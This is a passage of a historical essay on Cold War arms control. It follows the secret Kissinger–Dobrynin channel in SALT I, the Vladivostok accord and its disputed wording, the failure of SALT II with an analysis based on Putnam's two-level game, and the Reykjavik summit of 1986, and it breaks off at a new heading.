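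Moscow could also use the channel to get Nixon to put pressure on his own delegation. On 19 May 1972, three days before Nixon arrived for the summit, Kissinger wired Smith that the Soviets had complained through the "special channel" that the Americans were moving too slowly. Nixon wanted an agreement by the 24th. The Soviets had promised to send similar instructions to their own delegates. Smith could not tell whether the complaint was genuine or a bargaining tactic, but he had to hurry either way.

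Secretary of State Rogers was in a worse position. In March 1972 he told Dobrynin that Washington wanted submarine missiles in the agreement "one way or the other". Dobrynin asked what he meant, and Rogers said he didn't know the details. Dobrynin did know them, as Nixon remarked when he heard the story from Kissinger, who had given Dobrynin the details himself. A week before the summit, Nixon told Kissinger to warn Gromyko and Brezhnev not to mention the channel in front of Rogers, "because then we'd have to explain what the hell it is to him", according to a recording that the historian Richard Moss played in a lecture published by the Nixon Foundation. After the summit, according to the U.S. State Department, Dobrynin reported that Kosygin had little confidence in the coming trade talks unless Kissinger took part, since Rogers plainly "didn't know what he was talking about".

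The two tracks also produced different records. Smith's interpreters sometimes spent eight hours on a single reporting telegram to get the nuances right. The National Security Archive notes that Dobrynin wrote the only account of some of Kissinger's conversations in April and May 1972.

Moscow's advantage was mostly that its officials could tell which American statements carried the president's authority, while Smith, who made most of the formal statements, often could not. None of this shows that Moscow won a large concession by playing him against Kissinger.

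### Breakfast on 19 May

The White House had to tell its senior officials something before Nixon went on television on 20 May 1971. Garrity and Mahan found that Nixon had Kissinger see Smith early on the 19th, just before Nixon himself talked to Secretary of State Rogers, so that Smith would have no time to warn Rogers.

The U.S. State Department has published Smith's own account of the breakfast. He told Kissinger that he was more interested in the product than the process, and that the product looked good. But he saw immediately that the drafting was loose, that critics would mock two governments for agreeing to agree, and that announcing an ABM agreement in advance would weaken the American bargaining position. Kissinger offered to try for one correction but said he could change nothing else. Smith replied that he could take no responsibility for the drafting. Kissinger said he understood,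 and "knew who would be blamed if anything went wrong".

Kissinger reported to Nixon that Smith had reacted very positively. In his memoir *Doubletalk* (1980), Smith recalled that he "tried to make the best of it", and said he had also pointed out over breakfast that the freeze seemed to cover only ICBMs, a gap that would trouble the talks for the next year.

Nixon haltingly told Rogers about the secret channel, and said that events had moved fast while Rogers was abroad. To prepare for this, he had mentioned vaguely to Rogers in February that he might be "writing a letter or something", and he later cited that remark as proof that he had consulted him. Rogers said little to Nixon but complained to Haldeman for about an hour. Rogers said that he needed to be informed, though not involved, and that both Nixon and Kissinger had promised not to meet Dobrynin again without telling him. Defence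 Secretary Laird took the news more calmly, though he warned that the prospect of an agreement would make it harder to get money for ABMs. That afternoon Nixon received the rest of the delegation and listened to their report on the state of the talks, but did not tell them about the secret channel. Smith told them that evening.

Nobody resigned at first, so Nixon faced no immediate consequences, but relations with the negotiators did not recover. In the spring of 1972, Smith argued in the National Security Council for better submarine terms than Kissinger had brought home from Moscow. Kissinger answered that Smith had drafted the letter accepting them. When Smith said the White House had changed his draft, Nixon interrupted with "Bullshit!" Smith had threatened to resign if Kissinger went behind his back again. He gave notice after Kissinger's April trip to Moscow, staying only to open SALT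 II.

Moss recounts that in December 1971 the White House discovered that a Navy yeoman, Charles Radford, had been spying on Nixon and Kissinger to keep the Joint Chiefs informed. Nixon hushed up the spying, partly to protect the armed forces and partly because it gave him a hold over Admiral Moorer. The spying cannot be blamed on SALT alone, but it suggests that the president's senior officers expected to learn little by asking.

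### Senator Jackson's price

Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, knew more about strategic weapons than almost anyone else in the Senate, and colleagues who had not studied the subject tended to follow him. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Perle, 1987* (1987), Perle, his former aide, credits him with getting Safeguard through the Senate. Jackson had therefore helped preserve the White House's best bargaining chip, but he disliked what Nixon got in exchange for it.

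In 1972 Congress approved the Interim Agreement and, through an amendment by Jackson, asked that any later treaty set limits on American intercontinental forces no lower than those on Soviet ones. The amendment did not change SALT I, but it showed the next negotiators that unequal numbers would be hard to defend, even if American advantages elsewhere made up for them. The White House supported it, which outraged Smith. He asked Haig why the administration wanted "to vomit on our own work like that", and Haig said it was the way to get Jackson's vote for the Trident submarine.

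The careers of officials who had worked on SALT also suffered. Jackson blamed General Royal Allison, the Joint Chiefs' representative on the delegation, for advising Smith that American missile silos would not become too vulnerable within the agreement's five years. General Edward Rowny, who succeeded Allison, recalled in an oral history published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that he had learned of a deal in which Jackson would support the ABM Treaty and choose Allison's successor. Smith said that Allison's career was effectively over and that the administration dropped a number of other first-rate people. Arms Control Wonk calls it a purge of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, carried out while Nixon and Kissinger approved every new strategic weapons programme that Laird and the Chiefs wanted. Allison lost his job over the agreement even though he, like Smith, had not known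 about the channel and had learned the agreement's outline only the night before the public did.

Secrecy also made the agreements harder to defend later. Kissinger declined to testify to congressional committees on SALT I, citing executive privilege, and took questions from members at the White House instead. *What the Cross Examination of Kissinger Revealed*, a polemic on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, still criticized this during the debate on SALT II. In June 1974 Jackson accused Kissinger of secretly allowing Moscow more submarine missiles than the published limit. Kissinger denied it and had not intended to allow more, but his careless private clarification of July 1972 gave the charge some support.

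The channel was only partly to blame for Jackson's campaign. He also attacked the Soviet lead in ICBM launchers, which reflected what each country had already built and would have persisted under any freeze. Kissinger wrote in *The Detente Dilemma*, an extract from his memoirs in Time, that one camp of critics objected to SALT's principle rather than its terms. More openness would not have won them over, but it might have helped with senators like Jackson, who cared a great deal about the terms and first saw the submarine numbers when it was too late to change them.

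### Could the delegations have done it?

In the channel's defence, Kissinger estimates that the official machinery conducted at least 90 per cent of the SALT negotiations, and that the channel was used when the two countries, or the American agencies, were deadlocked. He also describes a drawback that his critics mostly overlook. While the departments did not know about the channel, they adjusted their positions towards what seemed feasible because nobody wanted to be blamed for failure. Once they knew that Kissinger would settle matters privately, they took extreme positions and left him to make the concessions. He writes that the channel was breaking down by the start of Nixon's second term. He concedes that its "procedural and human cost was high" and says it is no precedent for the future.

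Moss is more favourable, calling back-channel diplomacy "both a necessary and an effective instrument of policy", especially when it supplements ordinary diplomacy rather than replacing it. He credits the Kissinger–Dobrynin channel with calming several crises and preparing the summit. By his standard, the first months of 1971 were the worst period for SALT, because the delegation in Vienna was negotiating questions that the White House was settling elsewhere.

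Smith believed the channel had been unnecessary. He told GBH that the May 1971 deal was the one his delegation and the Soviets had been discussing the previous October, and that Washington could have had it then. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, Garthoff acknowledges that the channel produced a new basis for agreement, but he does not doubt that the delegations could have reached a similar outcome if they had been authorised to explore the same ideas.

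Semenov's hints in May 1971 cannot settle the question, because they came after Kissinger's offer. The only other evidence is the informal conversations of October 1970, which Moscow's ABM-only proposal soon superseded. They show that people in both delegations were considering the idea, but not that either government would have accepted it.

Garthoff's condition matters because the delegations lacked permission, and only Nixon could give it. Kissinger told Smith at breakfast that he had wanted to put the new approach into the delegation's formal guidance earlier that year, but that it "had not worked out that way", and that only a highly secret process could have produced the result. But that guidance took the form of presidential decisions, so Nixon could have ordered the change over his departments' objections, though he would have risked the leaks and the fight over Safeguard that he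 feared. Those were serious reasons for hiding the offer from the departments and the press.

They were much weaker reasons for hiding it from Smith. In January 1972 Kissinger sent him Dobrynin's thoughts on submarines "strictly for your own information", said nobody else had them, and asked for his reaction. Kissinger could have sent such a cable a year earlier, before he told Dobrynin he had no proposal on submarines.

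## Vladivostok, SALT II and the problem of approval at home

SALT II opened in Geneva in November 1972. The two governments wanted a permanent treaty on offensive weapons to replace the five-year freeze, and a treaty needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Congress had already asked for equal numbers in Jackson's amendment. Soviet negotiators wanted to keep the unequal numbers of 1972 as compensation for American nuclear aircraft in Europe and for British and French missiles. The delegations made almost no progress on this in two years, and Nixon, weakened by Watergate, could not settle it with Brezhnev at their last summit in the summer of 1974. He resigned in August, leaving the deadlock to Gerald Ford.

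### Kissinger's October trip

Kissinger, by now secretary of state as well as national security adviser, flew to Moscow in October 1974. In a report home, held by the Ford Library, he speculated that Brezhnev might wait for the American elections before committing himself. But according to *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, Brezhnev soon proposed an agreement lasting until 1985 that would allow the Soviet Union 2,400 launchers and the United States 2,200, counting heavy bombers as well as missiles. He also accepted an American proposal to let each side fit MIRVs to 1,320 missiles.

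Kissinger told Ford that the difference of 200 had little military importance. The United States was planning for only 1,976 launchers and would have to keep obsolete ones to reach even 2,200. He advised Ford to insist on equality anyway, because of "the adverse political reaction you might suffer". Brezhnev had suggested avoiding this problem by allowing both sides 2,400 in the text and having Ford promise in a private letter not to use the last 200. Kissinger later told Brezhnev that such a letter would be "extremely dangerous" and might not bind the next president, especially if Congress did not know about it.

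The briefing for Ford in Sonnenfeldt's *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State* set out a counter-offer. Moscow could have more launchers for most of the period, but 200 fewer MIRVed missiles until the totals became equal at the end.

### Two days near Vladivostok

Ford and Brezhnev met on 23 November in a sanatorium outside Vladivostok. According to the U.S. State Department's record, Ford said that Congress and the public would accept only equal final figures. Kissinger admitted to Brezhnev that he himself would prefer unequal ones on strategic grounds. Ford added that his opponents could use an unequal agreement to bring in an administration less committed to détente. Gromyko replied that Soviet leaders would face questions at home too, about American bases, the fleet in the Mediterranean, and British and French weapons.

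Ford then offered to stop using the submarine base at Rota, in Spain, after 1983. Late that evening Brezhnev proposed limits of 2,400 launchers and 1,320 MIRVed missiles for each side, which either side could reach at any time during the agreement. This was simpler than the American counter-offer and better for Ford, because he could announce complete equality and did not need a letter.

Brezhnev had given up his margin of 200 launchers and his claim to compensation for the American bases and the allied missiles. Ford gave up limits on heavy missiles, but the next morning he asked for a ceiling of 200 on those with MIRVs. Within the Soviet delegation, Dobrynin argued for accepting, since Moscow would not want more than that anyway, but Gromyko told Brezhnev it was out of the question. After a break of almost an hour, Brezhnev summed up the deal without the ceiling, and Ford dropped the request.

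Defence Secretary James Schlesinger had argued all year that throw-weight mattered more than the number of launchers, because the newest Soviet missiles could one day threaten the Minuteman silos. At Vladivostok Ford got the equal numbers Congress had asked for, but no limit on the weapons that worried the Pentagon most. Schlesinger was calm about the missing limit at first, because the agreement left Washington free to increase its own throw-weight.

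The leaders have a good claim to credit for this breakthrough. The last Geneva session before the summit had been unproductive, and the Soviet position on equal totals changed in Brezhnev's own conversations with Kissinger and Ford. However, *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (Huisken, 1980) reports speculation that Moscow had settled an internal argument over the summer, or had decided that a stalemate would endanger détente. If so, the meetings gave Brezhnev an occasion to make concessions he was already considering.

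### One missing word

When the first session ended after midnight, the leaders had still not agreed on how to count missiles carried by bombers. Ford wanted to count each bomber as one launcher, whatever it carried. Brezhnev objected that an aircraft with ten missiles was not the same as an aircraft with one.

The next morning, according to the U.S. State Department, Ford offered to count "any ballistic missile" on an aircraft if its range exceeded 700 kilometres. A ballistic missile climbs on a rocket and then falls towards its target, while a cruise missile, which the United States was developing for its bombers, flies on wings under engine power. Brezhnev repeated Ford's phrase once, then spoke only of "missiles". Ford sometimes left out "ballistic" too, as when he saw no problem in counting missiles with ranges between 600 and 3,000 kilometres. Summing up, Brezhnev said that each missile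 with a range above 600 kilometres would count as one launcher. Kissinger agreed to record the deal exactly as Brezhnev had stated it.

The Soviets drafted the record, an aide-mémoire, and delivered it to the White House on 29 November. It covered "air-to-surface missiles", without the word "ballistic". *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* warned Kissinger that this wording included cruise missiles and that he must challenge it. A bomber could carry 10 to 20 of them, so a hundred fully loaded bombers would use up as many as 2,000 of the 2,400 launchers allowed.

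Lodal had also pointed out that the draft omitted a rule against converting older launchers for heavy missiles. The final text, published by the Office of the Historian as *Aide-Mémoire*, restored that rule but kept the Soviet wording on air-launched missiles. Kissinger initialled every page and handed the document to Dobrynin on 10 December.

*START With the Lesson of Vladivostok*, a Los Angeles Times essay by a former member of Ford's staff, calls this "a colossal screw-up". The staff member had prepared options for the summit and could not get anyone's notes afterwards. When American negotiators tried to correct the wording in Geneva, the Soviets pointed to the signed paper.

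Huisken thinks the Soviet reading was justified. He argues that nobody in the United States was considering a long-range ballistic missile for bombers, so a limit on those alone would have been meaningless. He is wrong on that point, since the Air Force had recently dropped a Minuteman from a transport plane to show that it could be done. But the Pentagon's history gives his conclusion some support, reporting that Kissinger listed a 600-kilometre ceiling on cruise missiles among the summit's successes at a National Security Council meeting on 2 December. If the historians have paraphrased him correctly, he first understood the deal much as Moscow did, and the American interpretation hardened once officials saw how such a ceiling would affect the cruise missile.

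### The Backfire dispute

The aide-mémoire counted "heavy bombers" without defining them. The Soviet Union was then introducing its Backfire bomber, which could attack Western Europe and China and might reach the United States on a one-way flight. Lodal welcomed the word "heavy" because it would help Washington argue for counting the Backfire while leaving out the American FB-111, a medium bomber. Moscow insisted that the Backfire was not an intercontinental weapon. Kissinger said afterwards that Brezhnev "exploded" when Ford raised the subject at Helsinki in July 1975.

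American officials did not really believe that the Backfire was designed to attack the United States. The Pentagon had concluded that its main role was regional, and Schlesinger treated it as a political problem. The historian David Tal blames Schlesinger, his successor Donald Rumsfeld and the Joint Chiefs for insisting on weapons that the Vladivostok deal did not cover. His criticism is fair as applied to the Backfire, but they had a point about the bomber's effect on the Senate. Senators could easily understand the objection that a treaty on strategic weapons left out a bomber that could reach Chicago.

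The United States had started its cruise missile program in 1972 partly as a bargaining chip, but by 1975 the Pentagon wanted the missile for conventional as well as nuclear attacks. Dobrynin complained to Kissinger that American bombers might carry "11,000 free warheads" outside the ceiling. Each government was now asking the other to count a different weapon, and neither leader had mentioned either one in his summing-up.

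### Ford runs out of time

Jackson and his supporters argued that Washington should accept no limits on cruise missiles while Soviet throw-weight remained unlimited. In September 1975 Ford's government proposed allowing each side equal numbers of Backfires and cruise missiles above the ceiling, but Moscow refused. Ford dismissed Schlesinger in November, partly because of Schlesinger's quarrels with Kissinger.

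In January 1976 Kissinger tried again in Moscow. The Pentagon had backed a plan to count the Backfire in return for counting American ships that carried long-range cruise missiles. While Kissinger was away, the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs told Ford that the Navy had no programme to put such missiles on surface ships, which meant the Pentagon had backed a concession on weapons it did not plan to build. "I am dumbfounded by what you are saying today," Ford told him.

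Brezhnev offered to allow cruise missiles with a range of up to 2,500 kilometres on heavy bombers if each bomber carrying them counted against the limit of 1,320. He also offered to lower the overall ceiling to about 2,200. The Backfire would not count towards that ceiling, and the Soviets would give assurances about the aircraft's range. Kissinger wanted to work from these terms. In Washington, Rumsfeld warned Ford against giving away so much that they ended up with "a deal that can't be ratified here".

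Ford reluctantly proposed to settle everything else and leave both weapons for later. An American drafting paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library shows that, under such a deferral, the joint text would have limited only air-launched ballistic missiles, restoring the missing word "ballistic". Moscow rejected the deferral in March, when Ford was fighting Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination and Reagan was attacking him over the Soviet threat. Huisken reports that Ford's advisers persuaded him that another American offer would look bad politically.

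According to the Los Angeles Times essay, Ford may have lost the presidency because he did not finish SALT II. But he might equally have lost the nomination if he had signed it that spring.

### Carter's proposal of March 1977

Jimmy Carter wanted much deeper cuts than Ford and spoke of "wiping the slate clean of the packages Kissinger put forward", according to the Office of the Historian. In March 1977 he sent Cyrus Vance, his secretary of state, and Paul Warnke, his chief arms negotiator, to Moscow with a new proposal. He had already made its outline public. According to Huisken, the administration hoped to reach the Soviet political leaders directly, before their defence ministry could intervene.

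Carter proposed limiting each side to 550 MIRVed ICBMs, the number the United States already planned to have. Moscow would also have to cut its heavy missiles from about 300 to 150. In return, Washington offered mainly to give up the MX, a future mobile missile, and to accept some limits on cruise missiles. Vance also carried a second proposal, which kept the Vladivostok ceilings and deferred the question of limits on the Backfire bomber and cruise missiles. The Soviets had rejected that idea a year earlier.

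The Soviets angrily rejected both of Carter's proposals. Gromyko held a rare press conference and warned that if Washington reduced the Vladivostok ceilings, Moscow would again raise the question of American bases and the British and French forces. Carter's main proposal would probably have been easier to defend in the Senate than Ford's deal, since it addressed the heavy missiles that Jackson kept complaining about. But Brezhnev had already conceded a lot to get the equal ceilings of 1974, and Carter was asking him to concede more. A private inquiry through Dobrynin might have revealed Brezhnev's objection before both governments had taken public positions.

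The negotiators went back to the Vladivostok framework, and in June 1979 Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna.

| Subject | Vladivostok, 1974 | Carter's proposal, 1977 | Treaty, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 | 1,800–2,000 | 2,400, falling to 2,250 |
| MIRVed missiles | 1,320 | 1,100–1,200, of which 550 ICBMs | 1,200, of which 820 ICBMs |
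| Bombers with long-range cruise missiles | Disputed | Outside the MIRV limit | Within a joint limit of 1,320 with MIRVed missiles |
| Soviet heavy ICBMs | No increase | 150 | No increase |
| Backfire | Disputed | Curbs on its range | Outside, with Soviet assurances |

On bombers and the Backfire, the treaty closely resembled what Brezhnev had offered Kissinger in January 1976.

### Putnam's two-level game

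The political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). At Level I, the chief negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator's own constituents, such as government departments, legislators and interest groups, decide whether to ratify it.

A constituency's win-set contains every Level I agreement that would gain the necessary majority at Level II in a yes-or-no vote. Constituents cannot amend the text on their own, because any change reopens the bargaining at Level I. Two governments can ratify an agreement only if it lies in both win-sets. Other things being equal, larger win-sets make agreement more likely, but a negotiator whose win-set is known to be large can expect pressure to accept the least favourable deal inside it.

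The chief negotiator can refuse to bring home a deal that his constituents would have approved, so his own preferences matter too. Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it expects to gain, from involuntary defection, in which a leader would like to keep the promise but cannot get it ratified. The other side may find it hard to tell which has happened.

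Suppose every possible arms agreement has a value from 0 to 100, where 100 is best for Washington. Moscow will accept anything up to 60, and the president will accept 40 or more. If all 100 senators vote, the president needs 67 of them, and the 67th easiest to persuade wants at least 65. The president and Moscow can sign any agreement between 40 and 60, but the Senate will approve none of them. If they sign one anyway, the president will be unable to get it approved, a failure known as involuntary defection.

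A side payment is a benefit, often on a different subject, that a negotiator offers to win support. Suppose the president promises a new missile or a base in the senator's state, and the senator's threshold falls to 55. Agreements from 55 to 60 can now pass. The president gains most by offering side payments to senators near the 67th place, since he already has the easier votes and the hardest ones would demand more than he can offer.

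The same numbers illustrate the economist Thomas Schelling's point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who plainly cannot make a concession may get better terms than one who can. If the two leaders always settle halfway between the best and worst deals that everyone will accept, the result depends on the Senate as follows.

| Minimum for the 67th senator | Deals that everyone accepts | Halfway point |
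|---|---|---|
| 40 or less | 40–60 | 50 |
| 55 | 55–60 | 57.5 |
| 60 | 60 only | 60 |
| 65 | None | No agreement |

A senator who insists on 55 gains Washington 7.5 points compared with one who accepts 40. Washington does best if the senator's threshold is 60, but a small miscalculation would then ruin the deal. The president therefore has a reason not to win more support than he needs. If his side payment lowered the threshold to 45 instead of 55, the halfway point would fall to 52.5.

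Ford's plea at Vladivostok was close to Schelling's argument. Kissinger made it more believable by admitting that the extra 200 launchers had little strategic value, which left domestic politics as the only obvious reason to ask for them. Brezhnev agreed to equal numbers. But Ford had persuaded him that American politics required equality in launchers, not in throw-weight, and Jackson then attacked the agreement for leaving throw-weight unequal.

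### The Senate in 1979

Whose vote matters depends partly on the form of the agreement. Thirty-four senators can defeat a treaty if all 100 vote. American law also allowed the president to limit arms through an executive agreement authorised by ordinary majorities in both houses, which is how Congress had approved the Interim Agreement of 1972. In the example, the president would then need the 51st senator instead of the 67th. If that senator accepted 50, deals from 50 to 60 could pass the Senate without a side payment. But an agreement with only narrow support is easier for opponents to attack later, and senators may resent losing their power to block it. Brezhnev's private letter would have avoided a vote altogether, but Kissinger expected it to last no longer than Ford's presidency.

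Carter submitted SALT II as a treaty and, in effect, offered new arms and military spending in exchange for votes. Shortly before the Vienna summit he approved the MX, which he had been willing to trade away two years earlier, and in December he promised several years of growth in military spending. He could not win over Jackson, who had compared the treaty to the appeasement of the 1930s. The Backfire also remained a problem, and Croker found that it had by then become one of the treaty opponents' favourite issues.

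The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty in November 1979 by only nine votes to six, and 19 senators signed a letter setting out serious concerns. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December, and in January Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate. The Senate never voted on the treaty. The invasion ended any chance of approval in 1980, but Carter may already have lacked the 67 votes he needed. Nobody can know whether he did, because not all of the 19 senators had decided to vote against the treaty.

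Although SALT II never had enough support to become law, both governments said they would respect its main limits as long as the other did. These informal commitments restrained both sides for several years, and the United States did not deliberately exceed one of the limits until late 1986.

### Tests of the theory

Putnam offered his two-level game as a metaphor rather than a finished theory, and it is easy to misuse. An observer who infers the Senate's win-set from a treaty's failure cannot then use it to explain that failure. The win-set also changes over time. Jackson asked for equal numbers in 1972, and by 1975 many of the same critics were complaining about throw-weight, the Backfire and cruise missiles. A single threshold of 65 leaves out new weapons, Soviet conduct in Africa and an approaching election.

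Later models narrowed Schelling's claim. Keisuke Iida, in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (1993), showed that the effect of a domestic constraint depends greatly on who knows how tight it is. If only the leader knows, the other side may suspect a bluff and the talks may break down. If neither side knows, they may sign an agreement that fails at home. Helen Milner, in *Interests, Institutions, and Information* (1997), found that a hawkish legislature strengthens a negotiator only up to a point and that divided government generally makes cooperation harder. In the table above, the gain likewise grows until the threshold reaches 60 and then disappears.

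Case studies have given less support to the idea that leaders exploit such constraints on purpose. Putnam, Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson edited a collection of them, *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), in which Evans concluded that leaders seldom deliberately limited their own options and gained little when they did. Ford's case fits this finding, because he did not create the demand for equal numbers and could not have removed it.

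*Beyond Two-Level Games* (1993), Jeffrey Knopf's study of the negotiations over intermediate-range missiles in Europe, made a different criticism. It argued that allied governments, peace movements and officials on both sides influenced one another directly across borders, so the leaders were not the only link between foreign and domestic politics. This was partly true of SALT II, where European interest in ground-launched cruise missiles gave Washington another reason to resist the limits Moscow wanted.

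## Reykjavik 1986

SALT II left out missiles that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. The Soviet Union had been deploying one of these, the SS-20, since 1976. In December 1979 NATO responded by deciding to begin deploying American Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles by 1983, and to negotiate over the SS-20s in the meantime. The two chief negotiators tried to settle the matter privately in 1982 and failed. In 1986 Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Iceland and discussed abolishing far more than the missiles in Europe.

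### The walk in the woods

The talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) opened in Geneva in November 1981. Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if Moscow dismantled all its SS-20s and two older types of missile. Officials called this proposal the zero option. Caspar Weinberger, his defence secretary, had recommended it because he believed the Soviets would refuse and look bad. Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator, saw it only as a good opening position. According to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of James Graham Wilson's biography of Nitze, Nitze feared that Western European governments would lose their nerve before the missiles arrived.

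In July 1982 Nitze went for a walk outside Geneva with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky. He had brought four papers in which he argued for a single package, listed his assumptions (the first being that Moscow would not accept the zero option), suggested concessions and set out fifteen elements of a compromise. The two men went through them sitting on felled trees by the roadside. Under the compromise, NATO would give up the fast Pershing II and deploy only the slower cruise missiles. In return, according to Rowny, who led the parallel talks on strategic arms, the Soviets would cut their SS-20s to the same number.

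Nitze had permission to explore ideas but had not cleared the papers with anyone. A National Security Council staff member wrote that he had "strayed way off the reservation". On 15 September Reagan signed the White House's *Private INF Exchange* (1982), a decision to keep pressing for zero. He would not let Moscow keep fast ballistic missiles while the United States had only slow ones, but he told his officials to keep the private channel open.

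Moscow also rejected the plan, and Rowny recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that it did so before Reagan did. But in his decision Reagan asked officials to prepare for a possible Soviet response, so he had apparently turned the terms down before he knew Moscow's answer.

Kissinger's 1971 offer to Dobrynin had worked because Nixon stood behind it. Nitze and Kvitsinsky could speak more freely in the woods than at the negotiating table, but neither could commit his government. Moscow also learned what compromise Nitze, the chief American negotiator, personally considered fair, and later used this knowledge. In November 1983, after the two men spoke privately again, Soviet ambassadors told five Western European governments that Nitze had made a new offer. According to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*, they claimed he had proposed cancelling NATO's whole deployment if Moscow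 cut its SS-20s in Europe to 120. Nitze had made no such offer. The West German parliament approved the Pershing deployment anyway, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day.

The 1982 plan had some influence in Washington. Reagan did not accept its particular bargain, but in March 1983 he offered an interim agreement with equal numbers of warheads above zero, so he had accepted Nitze's view that a result other than zero could be acceptable.

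### Geneva before the summit

Talks resumed in March 1985, with separate groups for strategic arms, INF, and defence and space. Soviet negotiators linked all three, refusing cuts in missiles unless Washington limited SDI. When Reagan and Gorbachev first met, in Geneva that November, they endorsed a 50 per cent cut in strategic weapons but did not agree on what to count. By October 1986 the United States had proposed a limit of 4,500 warheads, with 5,500 as a possible interim step, while the Soviet Union wanted at least 6,400.

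The dispute over SDI was partly about what the ABM Treaty allowed. Under the traditional reading, the treaty banned developing and testing space-based defences. In October 1985 the Reagan administration decided that a broader reading, which would let it test newer technologies such as lasers, was legally justified, but it said it would keep to the traditional reading for the time being. A promise to comply with the treaty could therefore be based on either reading.

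Reagan made such a promise in a letter to Gorbachev on 25 July 1986. *The Strategic Concept*, a later chapter of the Nitze biography, sets out its terms. For five years, both sides would limit themselves to the research, development and testing that the treaty permitted. After that, a side that wanted to go further would have to offer to share its defences, provided both agreed to eliminate ballistic missiles. If they could not agree within two years, either side could deploy defences after giving six months' notice.

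Gorbachev replied in September by proposing "a quick one-on-one meeting". *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) contains papers from both sides, which show that they prepared very differently. Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan to expect no agreements and to avoid making the meeting look like a summit. On 4 October an American expert on the Soviet Union predicted that Gorbachev would be coy. The same day, Gorbachev told his team to prepare a position with "breakthrough potential" that would put strategic weapons first and take American interests into account.

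### Gorbachev's package and the overnight session

The leaders met on Saturday 11 October at Hofdi House in Reykjavik. According to the U.S. State Department record, Gorbachev said the Geneva talks were "virtually at an impasse" after considering 50 or 100 variants. He then proposed a package that would halve strategic weapons, with a substantial cut in Soviet heavy missiles, and would no longer count American weapons based near Soviet territory as strategic. It would also eliminate American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and the Soviet Union would stop asking for compensation for British and French forces.

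In return, both countries would promise not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for at least ten years and would test space-based defences only in laboratories. Gorbachev also wanted negotiations on a complete nuclear test ban. Reagan called the package encouraging but objected to the limits on SDI and to leaving SS-20s in Asia, because the missiles were mobile. According to the U.S. State Department, when the leaders met again that afternoon, Reagan said he had not had time to digest the Soviet paper and read out one of his own.

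Two groups of experts began work at eight that evening. Nitze led the Americans on arms control, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, led the Soviets. They spent much of the night discussing what a 50 per cent cut meant. Akhromeyev wanted each side to halve what it had, whereas Nitze wanted both to end at the same level. If one side had 10,000 weapons of some type and the other had 8,000, halving both would leave them with 5,000 and 4,000.

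Akhromeyev left the talks at two in the morning to consult Gorbachev and returned an hour later to accept equal ceilings, which became 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles (missiles and heavy bombers). The two sides also agreed to count all the gravity bombs and short-range missiles on a heavy bomber as one warhead. A hundred bombers with sixteen such weapons each would carry 1,600 weapons but count as only 100 of the 6,000 warheads. The rule suited the United States, which had more bombers, and encouraged both sides to rely on aircraft, which are too slow for a surprise attack.

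Savranskaya and Blanton criticise the American team for working from its January proposals and practically disregarding Gorbachev's new ones. The criticism is fairer on missile defence than on strategic arms, where the session settled a real dispute. The experts made no progress on SDI. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told Nitze that the American plan would require "an exceptional level of trust".

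On Sunday morning the leaders turned to intermediate-range missiles. Reagan suggested that the Soviet Union keep 100 warheads in Europe and 100 in Asia. According to the U.S. State Department, they settled on none in Europe and 100 in Soviet Asia, and the United States could have 100 on its own territory. They failed to agree on a mandate for test ban negotiations because Gorbachev wanted the talks to aim at a ban from the start and Reagan wanted to deal with verification first. SDI remained the main dispute, and they decided to hold an extra session that afternoon.

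### Ballistic missiles or all strategic arms

Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, met over the lunch break to work on a text. The drafts exchanged that afternoon appear side by side in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1986).

| Draft, 12 October | Limits on missile defence | By the end of 1991 | By the end of 1996 | After 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
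| First American | Only work the ABM Treaty permits, for as long as the cuts stay on schedule | Halve strategic arsenals | Eliminate offensive ballistic missiles | Either side may deploy defences |
| Soviet | No withdrawal from the treaty for ten years; no tests of space components except in laboratories | Halve strategic offensive arms | Eliminate the other half | More negotiations, which Gorbachev added orally |
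| Second American | No withdrawal for ten years; work the treaty permits continues | Halve strategic offensive arms | Eliminate offensive ballistic missiles | Either side may deploy defences unless both agree otherwise |

The American drafts would have abolished all ballistic missiles but kept bombers and cruise missiles. The Soviet draft would have abolished all strategic weapons, including heavy bombers, but left shorter-range ballistic missiles to another part of the package. The American version favoured the United States because the Soviet bomber force was small, but American bombers would have faced a harder task because the Soviet Union had extensive air defences and the United States had very few.

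Gorbachev noticed the difference when Reagan read out the second American draft. According to the U.S. State Department, Reagan said he had received a message upstairs that the Soviets were mainly interested in ballistic missiles. Gorbachev said they meant the whole "triad" of land-based missiles, submarine missiles and bombers. After some confusion, Reagan said he would be fine with eliminating all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." Reagan suggested that the negotiators in Geneva draft an agreement for Gorbachev to sign in the United States. The Soviet record, translated in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), contains the same exchange, in which Reagan lists bombs, battlefield weapons and cruise missiles.

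### The laboratory

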